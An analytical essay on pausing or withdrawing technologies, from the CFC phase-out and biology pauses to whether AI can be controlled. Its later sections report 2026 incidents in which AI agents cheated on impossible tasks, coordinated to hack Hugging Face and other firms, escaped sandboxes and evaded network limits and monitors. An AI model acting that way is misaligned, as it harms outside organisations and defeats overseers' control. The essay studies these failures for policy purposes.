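Scientists detected cheating on the CFC phase-out by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one type of CFC had been rising since about 2012, even though countries were reporting near-zero production. Scientists then used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. China increased its enforcement, and emissions soon fell. Scientists who reviewed the evidence in 2022 expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

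### Two pauses in biological research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and insert it into a bacterium related to ones that live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to put off giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The pause would last until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them.

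Scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments because they saw a plausible way for an accident to happen, though none had. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the work. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need both sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few kinds of experiment stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into binding rules for its grant-holders in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years as researchers gained experience.

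Nobody is known to have broken the pause, or to have fallen ill from an escaped organism of the kind the scientists feared. The pause was still reasonable, because the scientists could not have known in 1974 whether such organisms would cause harm, and the delay was short. The public lost very little, since no patients yet depended on the technique. Some participants later regretted that the meeting had led people to overestimate the danger. The weakened bacteria were an important part of the solution because they gave researchers something specific to develop during the pause.

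The second pause concerned gain-of-function research, which here means making a virus more harmful or better at spreading. Researchers do this to learn which natural changes to watch for, but the altered virus could escape. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for a year from January 2012.

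Several laboratory failures in 2014 made an accidental escape seem more realistic. Staff at a US government agency may have handled live anthrax that they believed was dead, the agency sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers elsewhere found forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they showed that even leading laboratories made basic mistakes. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

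The government lifted this pause in December 2017, after commissioning a study of the risks and benefits and getting advice from an expert board. Experts outside the funding agency then had to review any proposal that might create a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and consider, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question. Critics complained that the rules were vague, and only a handful of projects went through the review in its first years.

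The government replaced this system with a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump superseded the policy with an order to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research until his officials wrote new rules. They missed his 120-day deadline.

At Asilomar the scientists had invented precautions that reduced the danger, so they could settle the matter for decades. The 2017 review decided who would approve an experiment but left the altered viruses as dangerous as before, which may be why the argument recurred. The American pause also covered only federal funding, so it did not bind private or foreign laboratories.

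### How often do regulators act on a false alarm?

Hansen and Tickner found four regulatory false alarms among 88 alleged cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency in 2013. They gathered the cases from the literature and expert interviews to test a common objection to precautionary bans, that governments often ban harmless things. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk didn't exist.

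| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Regulation traded one risk for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms concerned food irradiation, a crop disease and swine flu. In 1976 the US government prepared to vaccinate the whole population against a flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what was known at the time, but it is an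 awkward example for supporters of precaution because the precaution itself apparently hurt people.

Cox (2007) made the main scholarly objection in *Regulatory False Positives*, which responded to an earlier version of the same review. He argued that the review's criteria classed some risks as real without evidence of actual or potential harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The Scientific Alliance, in an opinion piece on Cambridge Network, also complained that the definition made false alarms hard to find. The piece wrongly states that the review left the MMR vaccine's safety unsettled, but its complaint about the definition has some merit, because people may stop collecting the evidence that could show a product is safe once it leaves the market. The artificial sweetener cyclamate, which the US banned around 1970, was still in the "unsettled" group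 four decades later.

The sample cannot provide a false-alarm rate either, because it consists of alleged false alarms, many of them from a few critical books, rather than all precautionary rules or a random selection of them. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted in each, there would be 36 false alarms instead of four. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently, but remain confident that real false alarms are few.

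A larger problem is that the review judges false alarms by whether a risk existed, while someone considering a ban needs to know whether the ban would do more good than harm. Germany's reactors could certainly have had a serious accident, so closing them would not count as a false alarm even if coal smoke killed far more people than the reactors would have. Also, none of the four false alarms was a lasting ban on a technology in wide use. The review is therefore decent evidence that regulators seldom act against dangers that later prove imaginary, but much weaker evidence about how often they overreact to real ones.

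### What made withdrawal workable, and does AI have it?

The German and Montreal phase-outs were practical largely because governments could find the producers and check what they did. Users also had something else to turn to, though in Germany it was often coal. The biology pauses relied on funding and professional pressure instead. Frontier AI resembles these cases in some ways:

| Feature | German reactors | CFCs | Biology pauses | Frontier AI |
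|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Four power companies | A small number of chemical firms | Laboratories with shared funders | A few leading developers, with others close behind |
| Facilities | Impossible to hide | Large factories, though small illegal ones appeared | Ordinary laboratories | Large data centres for training, far less for running a copy |
| Substitutes | Coal, imports and renewables | Developed over about a decade | Safer strains or a delay | Depends on the task |
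| Verification | Simple | Trade records and air samples | Grant records and publications | Difficult |

Stopping the training of more powerful models looks like the more workable kind of AI withdrawal. Such training currently takes specialised chips and data centres that use as much electricity as a town, so a government can probably find the sites. Nobody depends on models that don't exist yet, just as nobody depended on recombinant DNA in 1974. There are few leading developers, but they work in competing countries, and a pause in one country wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, which was also a gap in the American pause on virus research. As training methods become more efficient, inspectors would also need to watch for smaller amounts of computing.

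Withdrawing models already in use would be harder. Unlike a closed reactor, a downloadable model can easily be copied, and people can run it on equipment that has many legal uses. Anyone can detect CFCs by sampling the air, but AI leaves no comparable trace. A data centre may look much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or serving a permitted one. Proposals for an international ban therefore have to include some other way to check compliance.

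AI would be easier to replace in some uses than in others. A company can replace a customer-service chatbot with staff or older software at some expense. A clinic that relies on AI to read scans may have nobody to do the work, and would need something like the CFC exemption for asthma inhalers. AI companies would also have less commercial reason to accept a ban than DuPont did. DuPont could expect to profit from replacements for CFCs, while a company that sells general-purpose AI has no obvious replacement to sell. Narrower systems might be a substitute for some customers, but they would have to be good enough that people stopped asking for the general ones.

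Germany's experience suggests asking what people would use the day after a ban, as well as what they might use in ten years. If a bank had to switch off its coding agents and replaced them with a less capable but poorly tested foreign model, it could have more accidents. A schedule that allowed time to hire programmers and test other tools would reduce that danger, but the bank would run the original agents for longer.

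## What would show that AI cannot be managed?

Some people who want to ban AI argue that nobody can manage it. This argument differs from the cases against Germany's nuclear reactors, which engineers could control, and CFCs, which worked as refrigerator makers intended. People who say AI cannot be managed may mean any of three things, which justify different restrictions.

Controlling AI may be impossible in principle. It may be beyond present methods, as heart transplants were in 1950. Or it may be possible now, but the people responsible have not done it.

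If control is impossible in principle, a moratorium makes little sense, because nobody could ever meet the condition for lifting it. Impossibility supports a permanent ban, but only where imperfect control would be too dangerous. People ride horses, for example, without perfect control of them. If control is beyond present methods, the natural response is a moratorium that ends when somebody demonstrates a method that works. If control is achievable and a developer has neglected it, an authority has good reason to suspend that developer's models until the developer fixes the problem. Neglect could justify a wider halt if every developer were guilty of the same neglect and fines had failed to correct it. Even then, it would not show that AI is unmanageable, because nobody would have made a competent attempt to manage it.

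### The argument from the halting problem

The best-known attempt to prove that AI cannot be controlled is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which argues that no program can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm people. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no method can do this for every program and input. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will stop, and then does the opposite.

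The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose someone has a checker that takes any program and its input and always answers correctly, in finite time, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Choose any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, isolated from the outside world, and then runs a routine that harms people.
3. If *T* eventually stops, the harmful routine starts. If *T* runs forever, the routine never starts. So the new program does harm exactly when *T* stops.
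4. Give the new program to the checker. The answer reveals whether *T* stops.
5. Because *T* and *I* could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that tests the even numbers above 2 one after another and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. So nobody can currently certify that the program is safe, however long it has behaved well.

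Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so the strategy would have to determine for every possible program whether running it would do harm. No algorithm can do this, so they conclude that nobody can guarantee containment.

### What the proof leaves possible

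The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that can handle every possible program, which a regulator doesn't need. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet people can prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can likewise write a particular program in a way that lets them check it. CSER adds that developers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

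Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this would help. Formal methods for checking software work only on restricted kinds of program, such as those for train scheduling, and Alfonseca and colleagues think a machine that could help end poverty or epidemics could not be restricted in this way. They may be right, but this is an engineering judgement and not part of the proof.

The proof also assumes that the checker must judge safe programs correctly as well as harmful ones. A checker that rejected everything it couldn't verify would turn away many safe programs, but no theorem rules out such a checker. Drug regulators do much the same. The FDA can't classify every possible molecule, but it refuses any drug whose maker hasn't shown it to be safe. In a related result, Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can't reach a verdict on every program but can have a checkable list that contains everything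 it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests building AI from parts with proven properties. In one design, a second program called a judge inspects each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless one. This works if the AI always finishes its calculation and the judge is always right. Melo and colleagues concede that writing the judge is the main difficulty. Agents are harder to check because they act repeatedly. A judge that inspects one bank transfer at a time could approve fifty that together empty the account. Melo and colleagues would therefore make every agent stop after a limited number of steps. This makes the agent's behaviour possible to check but doesn't by itself make the agent safe.

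Real computers have limited memory, so someone could in theory check an AI by trying every input, but in practice there are far too many inputs to try. A forty-character message takes up about 320 bits, which have more possible combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The more useful part of Pérez-Acle's work for regulators concerns rules that a program must never do a certain thing. Monitoring will eventually reveal any violation, but it can't prove that the program will never break the rule. A single accident can therefore refute a claim of perfect safety, however long the program had run without one. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, however, the hard cases were adversarial rather than typical. This is reassuring about ordinary code, but less so about an AI that writes programs to get past the checker.

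Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with about forty programs, each with only five internal states, that nobody had managed to prove would run forever. An online collaboration settled them all in 2024, so particular cases can be solved. But these took about twenty years, and a frontier model is far more complicated.

The halting problem is a poor reason to ban AI permanently. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that it applies equally to the software on a phone, and they accept that a checker with a small error rate may be possible. Computability theory can't be used to determine how small that rate would have to be when the accident is human extinction, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

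### Does someone have to prove that control is possible?

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the burden of proof on people who say that control is possible. He observes that computer scientists usually establish that a problem is solvable before spending money on it, and that nobody has done this for controlling AI. He calls a program that plays noughts and crosses fully controllable, but concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself. He also notes that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof holds only for arbitrary programs.

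Yampolskiy argues that control is impossible because there seems to be no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. He also thinks partial safety is not enough, because people get no second attempt after extinction. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares controlling AI to writing the most complex software ever on the first try, with no bugs for a hundred years or more.

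*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, breaks this argument into premises, which makes its weaknesses easier to see. Few engineers would deny the premise that complex software always has bugs. The premise that lasting safety requires having none is doubtful, since most bugs are harmless and operators can catch many of the others. Safety depends on the chance that a bug causes a catastrophe before anyone stops it. If that chance is 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is about 37%. If it is 0.01% a year, the chance is about 99%. Yampolskiy is right that neither figure is a guarantee, but a regulator would treat them very differently.

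He also offers a short proof that people can't predict a superintelligence. Anyone who could predict all its decisions would be as intelligent as it is, but by definition nobody is. At most, this shows that people can't predict every decision. A beginner can't predict a chess program's moves, but can predict that it will win and can turn it off. The proof doesn't settle whether anyone could turn off a superintelligence, which is the main point in dispute.

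Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that AI could kill everyone, but he objected to calling control impossible. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, he points out that such a claim covers every possible design, so one working design would refute it. Yampolskiy also quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who thinks early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is hard, unless they lead to a proof of impossibility. Christiano adds that such a proof would be useful because it would help everyone agree not to build dangerous systems.

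I think Yampolskiy's argument works better as a rule about what to allow than as a reason to believe that control is impossible. An airline has to show that its plane is airworthy, but not that flight is safe in principle. Similarly, a developer that exposes other people to a dangerous system may owe them evidence that it can control that system, even without a general proof about AI. This supports a moratorium on systems for which no developer can provide the evidence. The moratorium would become a permanent ban only if Yampolskiy is right that the evidence can never exist.

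His recommendations are milder than his theory. According to SciTechDaily's *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), a publisher's article about his book, he would sort AI into controllable and uncontrollable kinds and consider limited moratoriums and partial bans. He also says that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that safety cannot be partial when extinction is possible.

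### What the International AI Safety Report concluded

The International AI Safety Report 2026 judged that AI systems could not yet escape everyone's control, but found that they were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. These findings are some evidence that present methods may not be able to control future systems, but they don't show that control is impossible.

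### Five tests of unmanageability

Only the results of competent attempts to manage AI can show that it is unmanageable. Of the five tests below, only the one about stopping comes directly from a source, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. Two others adapt published claims. Yampolskiy predicted that AI failures would become more frequent and more serious as capability grew. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) finds no consensus on how to stop hallucinations, which are outputs that a model wholly or partly makes up. The tests about repairs and independent developers, and the results that would count against unmanageability, are a synthesis based on the definition of unmanageability and the history of product withdrawals.

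| Test | Result that suggests AI is unmanageable | Result that counts against this |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The same serious failure returns after a competent repair | It does not return over a comparable amount of use |
| Independent developers | Several of them try to prevent the failure and none succeeds | One succeeds with an equally capable system |
| Capability | Failures per task become more common or more severe in more capable models | Both hold steady or fall |
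| Stopping | Agents continue after an order to stop, or stop too late | They stop promptly in surprise drills and in real incidents |
| Route to a fix | After years of work, experts still agree on no remedy | They agree on one, and it works when outsiders test it |

The repair test requires people to define "the same failure" in advance. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's files, its developer blocks the delete command, and a month later the agent overwrites a database. The developer and a critic could disagree about whether this is the same failure. If they had agreed beforehand that the failure was "destroying data without permission", the overwrite would clearly count. But blocking one command is hardly a competent repair, so its failure would be weak evidence that nobody could do better. The rarer the original failure, the more trouble-free use is needed to show that a repair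 worked.

Failures at several companies are weaker evidence that AI cannot be managed if the companies share training methods or build on the same model. If customers at three restaurants get sick from lettuce grown on the same farm, the problem is probably the lettuce. One company's success can be more informative than several failures, because other developers may be able to copy it. But the successful company has to be doing similar work to the ones that failed, since a company could avoid failures by giving its agents only easy tasks.

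Accident totals can be misleading in the capability test. Suppose an old agent does a million tasks a year and fails seriously in 1 in 1,000, while its successor does 50 million and fails seriously in 1 in 10,000. Serious failures rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a year, even though each task is ten times less likely to end in one. The total might still justify restrictions, but it doesn't show that control gets worse as capability grows. The comparison would look worse for the new agent if its failures cut off a city's electricity while the old agent's only lost a few files.

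The stopping test is a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer access its systems. Homeland Security Newswire argues that organisations should test agents in teams, because individual tests can miss what agents do together, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggested. A model acts through a harness, the software that connects it to files, accounts and tools. An operator who can cut that connection can stop the model even if it disobeys. If a drill fails because the harness is badly built, the developer should fix the harness. Agents repeatedly getting around a well-built harness would be much stronger evidence that AI cannot be managed. A successful drill is less reassuring if the model could tell that it was a drill, and an emergency stop doesn't help with errors that nobody notices.

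Experts often disagree about a remedy soon after an accident, so the last test can't be applied right away. Regulators disagreed for only days about grounding the 737 MAX, and that would not have shown that the plane was beyond repair. Disagreement about a remedy after five years of well-funded research would be more serious.

Control is probably beyond present methods if several independent developers can't repair the same serious failure, the failure gets worse in more capable models, and operators can't reliably stop the systems. That conclusion would support a moratorium, but none of these tests could establish that control is impossible in principle, because someone might find a new method the following year.

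### A moratorium until hallucinations are predictable

Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, proposes a moratorium on using generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, in safety-critical systems. The moratorium would last until researchers can reliably predict hallucinations and developers have access to realistic test facilities. Her paper is mainly about weapons, but she applies the same argument to any safety-critical system, which she defines as one that could directly or indirectly injure or kill people.

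Cummings thinks hallucinations are impossible to eliminate, so she doesn't ask developers to do that. They could still reduce the danger if they knew when hallucinations were likely. For example, if shadows in tunnels made a self-driving car more likely to see things that weren't there, brighter headlights might help. Her main evidence of physical harm also comes from self-driving cars. In US federal data, about 10% of self-driving crashes happened because the car missed an object. Roughly twice as many happened because the car braked for an object that didn't exist and another vehicle hit it from behind. But these cars did not use generative AI, so the comparison is indirect.

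Her figures for language models need similar caution. She cites a hallucination rate of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing, but that model dates from 2023. She also gives rates of 33% to 79% for OpenAI models that were new when she wrote. Such rates depend heavily on the questions asked, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how often a current model would make a dangerous mistake in its own work.

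A moratorium could also prevent developers from learning what they need to know to end it. Cummings accepts that developers discover many faults only in real use, as happened with cars that braked when nothing was in the way. She proposes using public and private money to build physical test ranges, where systems can be tested in realistic conditions without endangering the public. She also wants a national research programme on hallucinations and better methods for testing and certifying AI.

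The return condition still needs a numerical threshold, because a tool that fails unpredictably once in a million uses may be safer than one that fails predictably once in a hundred. Suppose a hospital's AI writes 100,000 patient notes a year and makes dangerous errors in 2,000 of them. A second program flags 10,000 notes for a doctor to check, including 1,900 of the dangerous ones. It has predicted 95% of the errors, but 100 dangerous notes still end up in patients' files. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how many dangerous errors doctors make when they write the notes themselves.

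## What do the AI incidents of 2026 show about control?

In 2026, AI developers disclosed several real failures to which the tests of unmanageability can be applied. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers during tests, without being told to attack those organisations. Whether this suggests that AI is unmanageable depends on how good the safeguards were and what happened after developers repaired them.

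### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit a weakness in practice software and retrieve a code that proves it succeeded. OpenAI left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they all installed software from one shared internal store. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In its technical report, OpenAI said it had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate.

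Some ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found traces of other agents in the shared store and began leaving messages there.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with another research group, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they could produce the right code for any task. But some had read a published description of ExploitGym and reasoned that the scoring program would also check how they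 had obtained the code. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the right code would have been enough to pass, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Many joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One agent stopped for that reason, then carried on after another agent posted permission and a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells to customers, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

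The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. One agent put a small amount of private data in a public dataset. Agents also used an account at another company and an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud service. By 19 July they had administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data.

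Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own network led staff to begin stopping the tests, and a day later the two companies' evidence matched. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for about a week, having wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI found and shut down the last running version from the prototype's model family on 29 July.

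Most of the evidence about why the safeguards failed comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company had limited METR and Redwood to a short period around the attack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their remit excluded the safeguards and the planned repairs. They couldn't run the main model and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR said the report noted any important removals. One reader commenting on the report's LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. That seems too harsh on the findings about the agents, which rest on some 1,300 detailed records, but it is a fair warning about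 what the investigators were not allowed to examine.

### Was it a system accident?

The attack began much like a system accident. OpenAI called it a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. None of these would have done much harm alone, since an agent with an impossible task normally fails it and a note in a software store is harmless. Together, and with unknown flaws in the store, they let a group of agents do things no single agent could.

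But the system was not tightly coupled in the way Perrow described. At Three Mile Island four failures came within thirteen seconds, while OpenAI's staff had weeks to respond:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents and their message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
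- On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity made the store crash. Security staff found that agents had taken control of it, and they repaired it, but the leaders in charge did not grasp the importance of the message board.
- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said OpenAI had missed or failed to act on signs like these. OpenAI answered that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of them should have led to an earlier response. Perrow similarly defended the people who overlooked warnings before Three Mile Island. This defence is reasonable for the team that saw odd behaviour in May, but it is a poor excuse for the decision on 27 June, because responders had by then found the right agents and message board. So although nobody foresaw how the attack would start,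 OpenAI could have prevented it by stopping the test.

Unlike the valves and pumps in Perrow's examples, AI agents can also search for a dangerous combination of faults. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular gap in the safeguards. If 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, there is about a 70% chance that at least one finds it, and that agent can then tell the others. A developer that treats such gaps as rare coincidences will therefore underestimate the risk.

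### Anthropic, Meta, Google and government websites

The attack on Hugging Face prompted people to ask what other agents had done. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, which it declined to name. Staff had found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and that one model released harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

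Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company while Irregular, a security firm, was testing the model's hacking ability. Meta said a misconfiguration had given the model access to the internet. On 18 September Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a cybersecurity test. Google reported this only after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it.

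The break-ins were spread over a longer period than their disclosures that summer. Some of Anthropic's and all of Google's happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so the cluster of announcements doesn't show that agents had suddenly become harder to control, though it does suggest that developers had not been looking very hard for break-ins. Anthropic learned of its own from old records, which means that nobody stopped those agents for breaking in.

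On 25 September OpenAI disclosed less serious incidents from the summer, in which its agents searched US government websites. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that some agents found access keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere, which nobody had asked them to do. Neither agency found any harm.

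Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, separately said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. KTVU also lists an attempt to hack a Canadian government website, which Transluce reported on 28 September. Transluce said the agents behaved like OpenAI's but did not confidently attribute the attempt to the company.

### OpenAI's repairs and the failure in September

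Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced in August that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, but in this case it had sometimes rewarded cheating. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

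OpenAI isolated its agents more strictly during these weeks and began training them to stop when a task was impossible. It also required a second AI system to monitor the reasoning that its most capable models write out as they work. If that system raised one of the most severe alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

The next failure happened during a training run on 20 September. An agent had to identify a person from details in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent first tested the connection by asking about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions.

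Monitoring caught the September breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's safeguards had changed a good deal since July, with mixed results:

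| | Hugging Face attack, July | September failure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Not running | Running |
| Time from internet access to the alert that led to a stop | 11 days | About 15 minutes |
| How the run ended | Many runs ended by themselves; staff stopped the rest | Automatic stop failed; staff stopped it after about 2.5 hours |
| What agents reached | Hugging Face, other outside services, OpenAI's own network | A public chatbot |
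| Harm outside OpenAI | Private code and data copied | None reported |

OpenAI said its training had already penalised this behaviour, but the agent did it anyway. That is worrying because training was one of the main fixes. However, a model usually needs many attempts before a penalty changes its behaviour, so one breach during training is weak evidence that the penalty would never have worked. OpenAI abandoned that model and paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

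News reports give different dates for the September breach. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but OpenAI's own report, as quoted by Business Standard, gives 20 September. The later date also fits The Tribune's account that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so NDTV's date is probably a misprint. The 11 days seem to run from when OpenAI stopped the affected run. The wider pause began later, apparently on 25 September, so it lasted about six days.

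OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and barred internet access during training of its most advanced models. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with more effort.

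On 22 October METR and Redwood published a separate review, conducted earlier in the year, that had found several flaws in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. That number does not measure how serious the activity was, but Altman said in September that the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe event the company had seen.

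Both companies also delayed new models. In late September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. After going public in November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay would be longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

### Do these incidents show that AI is unmanageable?

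The case that AI is unmanageable rests on repeated failures. Agents from four developers broke into outside systems, and OpenAI's agents got onto the internet again after repairs in early July, and again after much larger repairs in August. OpenAI has also described a newer model that often kept looking for ways out of its isolated environment when earlier models would have stopped. If persistence makes agents both more useful and harder to contain, the problem could get worse as developers improve them.

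The break-ins at several companies are weaker evidence than they first appear, because carelessness doesn't show that competent safeguards would fail. Meta and Anthropic had set up their tests incorrectly, and OpenAI had ignored an alert and left its monitoring off. The repairs of early July were hardly a competent attempt either, because the people in charge of them didn't understand that agents were working together.

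The September failure did the least damage, but it is the best evidence that AI is hard to manage. OpenAI had spent two months on repairs, its monitoring was running, and it had strong reasons to prevent another failure. The July failure recurred within weeks if we define it as an agent reaching the internet without permission, but not, at least in that incident, if we define it as agents breaking into another company. The failed automatic stop is also a fault in ordinary software, which engineers know how to fix and test.

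People who find the incidents less alarming point out that the worst ones happened in tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later repeated its ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, and found that the models' tendency to compromise its infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold. If the number of attacking agents had fallen in proportion, there would have been about seven instead of 700, perhaps too few for an attack that relied on so many working together. But OpenAI made this measurement itself, and customers may give agents tasks that differ greatly from ExploitGym.

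OpenAI also said that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used its investigation to improve the monitoring's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. The quick alert in September is better evidence, because it came from a real breach that OpenAI had not foreseen. Reduced safeguards also explain that breach less easily, because OpenAI's case for the run's safety relied on the agent being unable to reach the live internet.

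The reported harm was limited, but people did not stop every case. The attack on Hugging Face had mostly ended before OpenAI knew about it, and Anthropic found its break-ins in old records. An agent that stops because its test is over has not been brought under control. The Hugging Face attack was therefore a loss of control, somewhere between a deviation and a bounded loss on Stix and colleagues' scale. The September breach was a deviation.

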